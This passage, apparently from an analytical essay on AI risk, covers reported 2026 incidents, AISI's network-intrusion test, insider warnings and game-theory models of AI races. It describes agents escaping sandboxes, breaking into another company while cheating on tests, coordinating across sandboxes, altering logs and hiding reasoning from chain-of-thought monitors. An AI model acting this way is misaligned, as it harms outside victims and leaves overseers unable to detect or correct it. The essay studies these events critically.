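But the incident is worrying because the controls failed even though the agents were only trying to pass a test. That goal was enough to lead them into another company's computers. They also cooperated across sandboxes that should have kept them apart, and they tried to alter the records people would need to find out what had happened.

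Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the incident by slowing frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards. The company says the working time it recorded on safety and alignment research rose 77% between January and September, with much of the growth after the incident.

Other companies have had similar trouble. METR says that Anthropic reported agents escaping from sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, METR had already concluded that agents at AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human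 knowledge (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of the institute's routine cyber tests. In September, AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks reach a target through software or services it depends on. So more capable models do not automatically behave better, even after a company has had a serious scare.

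### Britain's hardest network test

AISI also tests how well models can attack when told to. It spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it had no deliberate way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken control of the network's research section without human help.

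| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

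Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for or responding to intruders. One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no passwords. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most organisations' networks today, didn't rely on cloud services.

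Twelve successes out of twelve therefore show that GPT-6.2 Astra is very reliable against this network, but not that it could break into most companies. The change between generations is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the same test every time, so the favourable conditions alone can't explain Astra's success. AISI also thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed.

Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise the networks of some British companies on their own.

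He also expects models that anyone can download to reach a similar level during 2027, because they are four to six months behind the best models. A company can monitor and cut off people who use its model through its own service, but not a criminal who runs a copy on their own computers.

### Is control growing more slowly?

Nobody has a measure of control comparable to METR's time horizon, which doubles every 3.6 months. The second premise therefore rests on individual cases, and some of them are evidence against it. OpenAI put more effort into safety after July. METR and AISI can now find faults in models before the public uses them, and AI can help defenders search their own software for weaknesses.

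The stronger evidence suggests that control is not keeping up with AI progress. METR's tasks and AISI's network, which are among the best tests available, both became too easy for AI models sooner than their makers wanted. In October METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and that protection disappears as the models improve.

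Control may also lag because AI helps most with work that a computer can check, and much safety work isn't like that. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI can speed up training but can't yet invent good tests, testers will fall behind unless companies hire many more of them or slow down. This lag could shrink if models get better at open-ended work, so it is mainly a concern for the next few years.

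### Why powerful AI might change society slowly

The most serious objection to the argument is to its third premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI will affect society gradually. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt them. A better model can appear overnight, but a hospital has to buy it, test it, train its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and change how people work. Electric motors were available for decades before factories gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. The paper argues that adoption is slowest where mistakes are most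 dangerous, which gives society more time to adapt in the areas where it most needs that time.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to loss of control. They argue that an AI system will have to prove reliable in less important decisions before anyone lets it make important ones. If a system pursued the wrong goals, its owners would usually notice at that stage and would not give it more important decisions to make.

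With Rishi Bommasani, they updated the case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They now call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. So someone can accept METR's figures and still expect no sudden upheaval.

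Tests on real work support them. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had difficulty picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to let AI check AI. However, two Claude models matched a hired contractor at analysing a data centre.

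A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found the same gap in software. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

A large speedup in coding can produce a much smaller increase in releases. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and planning, testing, review and approval take the rest. If only coding changes, and it becomes 2.8 times as fast, a release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of the old time, so a team can make about 30% more releases. Even infinitely fast coding would allow only 56% more, because the other 64% of the work would remain. The 36% is an assumption, but a similar limit applies to any process in which AI speeds up only some of the steps.

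### Harms that need no wide adoption

Slow adoption is a very good answer to some fears about AI. Mass unemployment can't happen until employers reorganise work around AI, and doctors can't lose their judgement by relying on a system their hospital hasn't bought. The delay gives governments time to notice such problems and respond. People who expect most office jobs to vanish within a year or two have to explain why 180% more coding led to only 30% more software.

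Criminals who want to use AI to break into a hospital's network don't have to wait for a training programme, liability insurance or a committee's approval. They don't need a reliable tool either. An agent that succeeds half the time is of little use to a surgeon, but at a few hundred dollars an attempt it could be very useful to a thief, who can try again or move on to another victim. Attacks using AI have already happened outside simulations. Engadget reports that one took down some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days.

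Slow institutions can make this danger worse. A hospital that takes years to adopt a new AI tool may also take months to replace an old computer system. Haigh advises organisations to fix known weaknesses within hours, and to take offline any internet-facing system they can't repair or monitor. Slow change protects people from sudden unemployment, but it also leaves them exposed to theft and sabotage if attackers' tools improve every few months and defenders' habits take years to change.

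Defenders of the normal-technology view can answer that attackers face friction too, because in a real attack they would have to get past the model's safeguards, find a way into the network and avoid detection by anyone monitoring it. AISI makes the same point about its own result. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They and the people who want a slowdown therefore agree on much of how to prepare for cyberattacks, but disagree about whether to restrain AI development as well.

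The Hugging Face incident is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Nobody had adopted the prototype or put it in charge of anything important, so the agents were still at the early stage when, on this account, a system's bad behavior is discovered. It was discovered, and OpenAI could then study what had gone wrong, but only after the agents had broken into another company. This early stage works as a safeguard only if failures during it stay small, and that becomes less likely as the systems under test become more capable.

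AI research may be the hardest case for the view that AI will bring slow change, because a company that invents a better model can use it the same day, without waiting for a hospital board or customer to agree. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. Research still has slow steps, such as running large experiments and deciding which results matter, and OpenAI says that people are still central to it. However, METR found no convincing sign at Anthropic that such steps would hold back progress over the next year. If Anthropic's rate of improvement falls back during 2027 while its models keep getting better at research tasks, that will be strong evidence that bottlenecks limit AI even inside the companies that build it. If the rate doubles again, the case for expecting slow change will be much weaker.

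## Whether the people giving the warnings should be believed

AI companies have models that outsiders can't examine, so part of the case for worry depends on what insiders say. Their warnings are testimony, which people judge by asking whether the speakers are in a position to know, whether they reached their views separately, what they lose by speaking, and how often they have been right before.

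Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows why these questions matter:

odds after a warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

Suppose you put the chance of some danger at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19 (all figures here are invented). An expert would warn you 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. The expert's warning therefore multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 19, or about 17%. A second warning, from an equally reliable expert who reached the same view independently, would raise the chance to 46%. If the second expert is only repeating the first, the chance stays at 17%.

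### What insiders said in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, a few days before Amodei published his essay. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026).

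Coxon called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He said researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He wanted companies to coordinate and suggested that preventing a race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

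Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more worried (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)).

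Some OpenAI staff had doubts too. Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called a real loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

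Employees were also organising. In July, more than 1,100 staff at frontier companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). After Coxon left, workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google met in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some urged their executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. A new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, set out to help workers hold their companies to the companies' safety commitments (The Irish Times). "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote of Coxon's posts.

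### What they have seen and what they predict

These statements mix things the speakers know from their jobs with guesses about the future.

| Speaker | Known from the job | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Models notice when people are testing them, and colleagues voice more fear in private than in public | AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 |
| Hubinger | Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence | A better than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade |
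| Pachocki | OpenAI is becoming less able to monitor its models' reasoning | Jumps in capability as large as recent ones or larger, with AI increasingly driving its own development |

Pachocki's observation is the most useful of these because it is specific. OpenAI's models write out their reasoning in steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. The company reads those steps for signs of cheating or deception, but tries not to reward or punish the model for them during training, so that the model has no incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's evaluations show it can rely on this method less and less. The models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and the company has to supervise those messages. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. This is an unflattering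 claim for a chief scientist to make about his own company's main safety check, and outsiders with enough access could test it.

Coxon offers much less, since he had been at Anthropic for only four months and told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. He had found its safety efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which summarises his Wall Street Journal interview.

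Forlini quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who complained that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company because he revealed no private information about their practices. Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down*, also wanted harder evidence of what Coxon had seen. Krietzberg is right that Coxon is not a whistleblower in the usual sense. His testimony is good evidence that people who build AI are afraid of it, but much weaker evidence that a particular company did something wrong. Coxon was also willing to say that Anthropic had not cut corners so far, which makes him more believable because it weakened his own story.

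Insiders have less of an advantage when they forecast. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* argues that most of those predicting extinction know very little about the fields where they expect the disaster to begin. Training language models, for example, gives someone no special insight into how hard it is to make and spread a pathogen. The percentages also look more exact than they are. Inside a lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). So Hubinger's figure is better read as a sign of how seriously he takes the risk than as a measurement of it.

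Two sceptics doubt the forecasts but take other parts of the warnings seriously. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, but finds his first-hand account of the thinking inside the two companies plausible and disconcerting. The computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He sees the danger as coming from agents that have hacking tools and weakened safeguards and run for days without supervision, and he too wants the companies to stop racing to make such agents more powerful.

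### How many separate witnesses there are

A letter with 1,100 signatures is far weaker evidence than 1,100 independent judgments, because the signatories work in the same few companies, read the same research and belong to some of the same group chats. Many of them may have formed their views by listening to each other.

The attention a warning gets is no evidence that it is true. Jan Leike's very similar post about resigning from OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, so Coxon's reached a far larger audience without making a much stronger case. Lichtenberg attributes part of the difference to an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for when a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones.

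What people gave up to speak out is a better guide. Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still has equity in OpenAI. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement so that he could keep criticising the company. These sacrifices make it harder to believe that the speakers are insincere, though they could still be mistaken. But Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* notes that critics of AI companies can also win podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups.

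### Are the warnings marketing?

The most common reason for dismissing the warnings is that they help sell AI. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who talk about extinction really mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio likewise says in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that such warnings advertise the technology's extraordinary power.

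The timing lends this argument some support. Hubinger posted his estimate weeks before a planned share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Investors did not seem to mind. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, describes the prospect of an apocalypse as "surprisingly bullish".

Big Technology replies that the warnings would be terrible marketing. They led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when both companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. Peck's report weakens that reply a little, since investors may have expected the politicians to do nothing.

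Hubinger's own history is a better answer. He probably believes his warnings, because he gave them to colleagues in private before he gave them to the public. In November 2025 he posted, under the name evhub (2025), *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic. He thought most current models were "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. In September 2026 he still called the risk from existing models low and placed the danger in later systems, according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*.

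A sales motive also explains only half of what he said. A bank considering an AI agent may be impressed to hear that the technology is powerful, but it would probably be put off to hear that the seller has no plan for controlling later versions.

### Rules that would shut out rivals

Some people also suspect that leading companies talk about danger to get rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Karpf argues that Amodei has consistently called for regulation, but only the kind that favours Anthropic, such as requiring every company to adopt the tests and audits Anthropic already has.

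Alex Bores, a New York legislator, alleges that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

These accusations are hard to reconcile. A company that wanted rules heavy enough to crush its smaller rivals would have reason to welcome compulsory audits. The suspicion is still reasonable, because a company might support light rules that suit it and oppose the rest. But that suspicion is mainly a reason to distrust a company's draft of a law. The danger could be real even if the company's preferred remedy is self-serving, in which case someone else should write the rules.

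The charge also fits Coxon badly, because he was leaving the industry altogether and a ban on improving models would restrain the leading companies most directly.

### Attention to harms that already exist

The summary of Seymour's article reads, "This extinction fantasy distracts from the real damage AI is already doing." In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) thinks the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein as saying, "The risk isn't the software. It's the technofascists." She also denies that superintelligence is coming.

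For example, Shultz thinks Coxon's thread and a mathematical breakthrough "swallowed up" two stories from the week Coxon resigned. The Intercept published details of the Pentagon's contracts with leading AI companies, and The American Prospect reported that Anthropic was building a system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development.

Drawing attention away from present harms is a real drawback, though a true warning can do it as easily as a false one. It is less clear that the effect lasts. Lichtenberg attributes some of Coxon's reach to existing anger about data centres and electricity bills, so concern about present harms may have helped the warning spread. Senator Bernie Sanders, one of the most outspoken people on extinction, calls for a halt to new data centres and a ban on superintelligence in the same statement. The critics' point is strongest against anyone who would spend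 all the available money and political effort on future systems and leave surveillance and pollution for later.

### The alarms of 2023

People have heard warnings like these before. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Bengio and Musk signed it, and Musk launched xAI the same year. That May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton signed it.

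The companies did not pause. They built far more powerful models, and no catastrophe followed.

This counts against the pause letter, which treated the next generation of models as too risky to train without a break. Amodei still thinks a pause "made little sense" then. He signed the extinction statement, so he evidently took the danger seriously but thought stopping in 2023 would do little about it. His later call for a slowdown doesn't imply that the letter was right.

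The extinction statement is harder to judge because it gave no date. Three years without a disaster neither refute it nor show that its signatories had foresight. Even a forecast that gives a probability can take many years to test. If the risk were 10% over ten years and spread evenly, three years would pass without disaster about 97% of the time. Hubinger expects the danger to come from later, more capable systems, so on his view quiet early years are even weaker evidence.

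More specific predictions have a mixed record. Newport remembers a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, many people in the field thought for most of the 2010s that they might have to solve alignment on the first try or face extinction, and some researchers now believe most of the work is done. But people who warned of behaviour like the cheating and hacking by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 were right, even though the models of 2023 weren't capable of it. Mistakes about timing have gone in both directions, since Hinton once thought general AI was decades away. The record gives more reason to doubt insiders' dates than their descriptions of how AI systems could misbehave.

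### The chief executive who warns and sells

Amodei's warnings are the hardest to take at face value, because he says that AI could do catastrophic harm while his company sells it and prepares to sell shares to the public. Karpf doesn't doubt his sincerity, but observes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

Amodei's conduct supports more than one interpretation. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, lists its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its work on custom chips and its heavy spending to speed up AI research. Amodei answers with a list that includes delaying the release of a model called Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China and supporting controls on chip exports. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi agrees that the choices on Amodei's list were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them.

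Amodei may believe that having a careful company at the frontier is better than leaving the field to careless ones. He may believe in the danger but want the money more, or he may not believe in the danger at all. His spending is useful evidence about which explanation is true, but none of them would show whether AI is dangerous.

Suppose a chief executive would warn the public 80% of the time whether or not the danger was real, because warnings are good for business. Since the warning is equally likely either way, Bayes' rule implies that a listener who put the probability of danger at 5% should keep it there. The warning is then worthless as evidence, but the executive's motive is no reason to go below 5%. A self-interested warning would be a sign of safety only if executives warned more often when there was no danger.

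A warning is also more credible when it commits the speaker to something. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that humanity might lose control of AI that improves itself. This was striking because his boss, Zuckerberg, had opposed a slowdown. But the statistician Will Fithian noticed that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or the government should make it do so. Either statement would have given Wang something to lose if he did not mean it.

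### Evidence that doesn't depend on trust

Suppose the head of an aircraft company warns, a week before selling shares, that the wings of its next plane may crack. Journalists could argue for months about the motive, but an engineer could test the warning by loading a wing with weights until it bends.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had escaped from test environments and accessed real computer systems in three incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no shares to sell, separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test, according to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*. The institute's report and the outside investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face support the claim that companies have trouble containing their present models. Readers can accept that claim without trusting Coxon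 or Amodei.

Outsiders could check Pachocki's claim in a similar way. They could train several generations of models to hide a known fault, then count how often a monitor catches the fault by reading the models' chain of thought. If the monitor catches it less often in each generation, he is right about the trend.

Such checks matter just as much when insiders are reassuring. Pachocki also writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the institute found that Astra made more unsanctioned attacks in simulations than its predecessors. Both may be true, since they concern different behaviour, but anyone who relied on Pachocki's essay alone would not have learned about the attacks.

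No test can confirm a forecast about superintelligence before anyone has built it. Evaluators can only find out whether new models are getting easier or harder to control, which would make the forecast more or less believable. Until they do, the insiders' word is enough to justify considering the worry seriously and sending in inspectors, but not enough on its own to justify a long halt to development.

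Inspectors also need access to the models. Outlook India reports that OpenAI let the institute test Astra before release, while Anthropic had not given its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to the institute or to any other security organisation outside the United States.

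## Why one careful company cannot make an industry safe

Even if one frontier company did everything right, the public would still be exposed to its rivals' models. If the company were losing customers to those rivals, its managers would also have to decide how long they could stay careful.

Part of the trouble is external cost, the harm a company's decision does to people outside the company. OpenAI chose to run its July 2026 hacking test with reduced safeguards, but Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in. The damage was small that time. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Most of the victims would never have been customers of the company responsible.

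The rest of the trouble is a collective action problem, in which each member of a group does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For example, each fishing boat gains by catching more, but if every boat does so, the fish run out.

Either problem can exist without the other. A company with no competitors can still pollute a river. Two soft-drink makers can waste large sums on advertising that cancels out, without harming anyone else. *To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical study of AI races, starts from a case in which a disaster harms only the developer that ignored safety. Outsiders would have little reason to interfere with such a developer.

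Frontier AI probably has both problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how a race to the bottom could start. One company cuts its safety testing to release a model sooner, and its rivals do the same to keep up. They all end up with less safety than they wanted and roughly the same market positions as before.

### Two companies and one prize

An example with invented figures shows why good intentions may not be enough. Two companies are building the same kind of powerful model for a market worth 100. Each can be careful or rush. If there is a disaster, the market disappears and each company also loses an amount D.

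- If both are careful, they split the prize equally and the chance of disaster is 2%.
- If only one rushes, it takes 80% of the prize and the chance of disaster is 10%.
- If both rush, they split the prize equally and the chance of disaster is 18%.

A company's average payoff is its share of the prize times the chance of avoiding disaster, minus its loss in a disaster, D, times the chance of disaster. When D is 100, two careful companies get 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 100 = 47 each. If only one rushes, it gets 0.90 × 80 − 0.10 × 100 = 62, and the careful one gets 0.90 × 20 − 0.10 × 100 = 8. If both rush, each gets 0.82 × 50 − 0.18 × 100 = 23.

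| One company's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 47 | 8 |
| It rushes | 62 | 23 |

Each company gets 15 more by rushing, whatever its rival does. So both rush and get 23 each, though they could have had 47 each, with a ninth of the risk, if neither had rushed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even when both companies understand the danger and neither is reckless by nature.

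If one company is careful anyway, its payoff falls from 23 to 8 and the chance of disaster falls from 18% to 10%. That is still five times the risk the public would face if both companies were careful.

The table also leaves out people outside the two companies. Suppose a disaster would do 800 of damage to them. Their expected loss is 16 if both companies are careful and 144 if both rush, but they don't get to choose. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* similarly argues that, in the real world, those with the most power to restrain AI have the least interest in doing so.

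Cooperation between the companies would not necessarily protect outsiders. Suppose being careful costs the two companies 60 in total. Switching from rushing to being careful raises their combined payoff by only 48 before that cost, from 46 to 94, so both would prefer to keep rushing even if they could sign a binding agreement. Outsiders would have gained 128 from the switch. An agreement can solve the companies' collective action problem and still leave the public with an external cost.

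### When care pays for itself

The result changes if each company has more to lose. Against a careful rival, care is the better choice when

49 − 0.02D > 72 − 0.10D,

and against a rival that rushes, it is the better choice when

18 − 0.10D > 41 − 0.18D.

Both simplify to 0.08D > 23, or D > 287.5. Above that level, each company does best by being careful whatever the other does, so nobody has to organise a slowdown. But that threshold is nearly three times the value of the whole market.

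Zuckerberg argues, in effect, that real companies are already above the line. Thomas (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* that Zuckerberg thinks labs would face "significant" liability if their models caused harm, and so have a strong incentive to prevent it. He also thinks customers will punish carelessness, because trust and alignment are becoming what distinguishes one model from another. He wrote, "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind."

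In the example so far, the careful company loses as much in a disaster as the one that rushed. Courts could make liability more effective by imposing an extra penalty after a disaster only on companies that rushed. With D still at 100, a penalty of just over 150 would be enough to make care the better choice.

Bankruptcy limits what liability can do. If a company owns 100 in total, it can't lose more than 100, and a court that orders it to pay another 150 will collect nothing. Once a disaster is big enough to ruin the company, one ten times bigger costs it nothing extra. Liability therefore works well for harms a company could pay for, such as a data leak, and gets weaker as the harm grows.

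Thomas notes that Meta had agreed a few weeks earlier to pay up to $18 billion to settle lawsuits alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, though it admitted no wrongdoing. Liability can therefore be expensive for a large technology company, but it can also come late. Meta had run both products for well over a decade by the time it settled.

The damage that Amodei fears is more than ten times as large as that settlement. Even a company that investors value at $2 trillion might be unable to cover it, because most of that value is an estimate of future profits, which could vanish after a disaster. If AI killed everyone, no court would be left to award damages. The people running the company would die too, which gives them a strong personal reason to be careful, but concern for their own lives alone doesn't account for the eight billion others at risk.

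Meta delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safer and more secure, according to AP (2026), and Zuckerberg points out that it didn't first ask its competitors to do the same. He also says Meta uses independent evaluators in several areas and devotes the "significant majority" of its computing power to products for users rather than to self-improving AI.

The delay is evidence that a company can take some care on its own. But a more secure agent also protects Meta's customers and reputation, so Meta kept much of the benefit. A delay that mainly protected outsiders and made Meta lose its place in the market would be stronger evidence.

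*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) accepts most of what Zuckerberg says about incentives but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that liability, regulation and customers give a company reason to invest in safety, and that a company guaranteed to be first would invest as much as those incentives justified. Competition can push investment below that level.

The two-company example shows the same thing. With D at only 100, a company facing the same risks but no rival would get 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 100 = 96 by being careful and 0.90 × 100 − 0.10 × 100 = 80 by rushing, so it would choose care. When there are two companies, the same liability does not stop either from rushing.

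### What the market can see

Huang relies on the market more than on the courts. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026) reports that he advises companies to go as fast as they can but to pause whenever the work seems out of control. Huamani reports that Huang thinks innovation and safety are compatible, and that each company should pace itself until it is confident the market would appreciate what it releases.

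In the example, his argument is about the 80% of the prize that the rushing company takes. This share would be smaller if customers avoided products from companies that rushed. With D at 100, rushing becomes worse than taking care once the share falls below about 63%, because 0.90 × 63.3 − 10 is 47, the payoff from care. Reducing the share that far is much easier than tripling the company's losses. If Zuckerberg and Huang are right about customers, the race could end without any new law.

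So a lot depends on what customers notice. They will notice if an agent deletes their files or invents figures in a report, and may switch to a competitor. They are much less likely to notice that a model behaves well only because it can tell when people are testing it. The prototype behind most of the break-in at Hugging Face never went on sale, so customers had no product to reject. In *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground*, Kelly (2026) describes how security incidents involving agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had made safety the main topic at the conference where Huang spoke. Whatever incentives the three companies had were not enough to prevent those incidents.

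Huang's advice also depends on how dangerous a company thinks its own work is. Huang puts the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). A company that agrees with him has no reason to pause over that risk, however much it would lose if the world did end.

Even slight optimism about the danger makes a company much more willing to rush. Suppose a company believes that rushing against a careful rival raises the chance of disaster from 2% to 3%, rather than to 10%. It would then choose care only if D were above 2,860, about ten times the earlier threshold. When companies disagree about the danger, the most optimistic one has the most reason to rush, and the others have to respond to it.

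### "Racing to the Precipice"

The two-company example assumes fixed shares and risks. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) instead let each competitor choose how much safety to give up, and work out how the danger depends on the number of competitors and what they know.

In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

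A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is what the paper calls enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Giving up safety can raise a team's score by at most 1. Skill therefore mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a weak team can win by skimping on safety when µ is small.

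Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable it or any other team is. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

1. Its chance of finishing first rises by ε/µ. Finishing first instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/µ.
2. It would have finished first anyway in one race out of n. In those races a disaster is now more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n.
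3. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(e × n).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n. More teams and more enmity both raise it.

The paper then repeats the analysis for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set at 2, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

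| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
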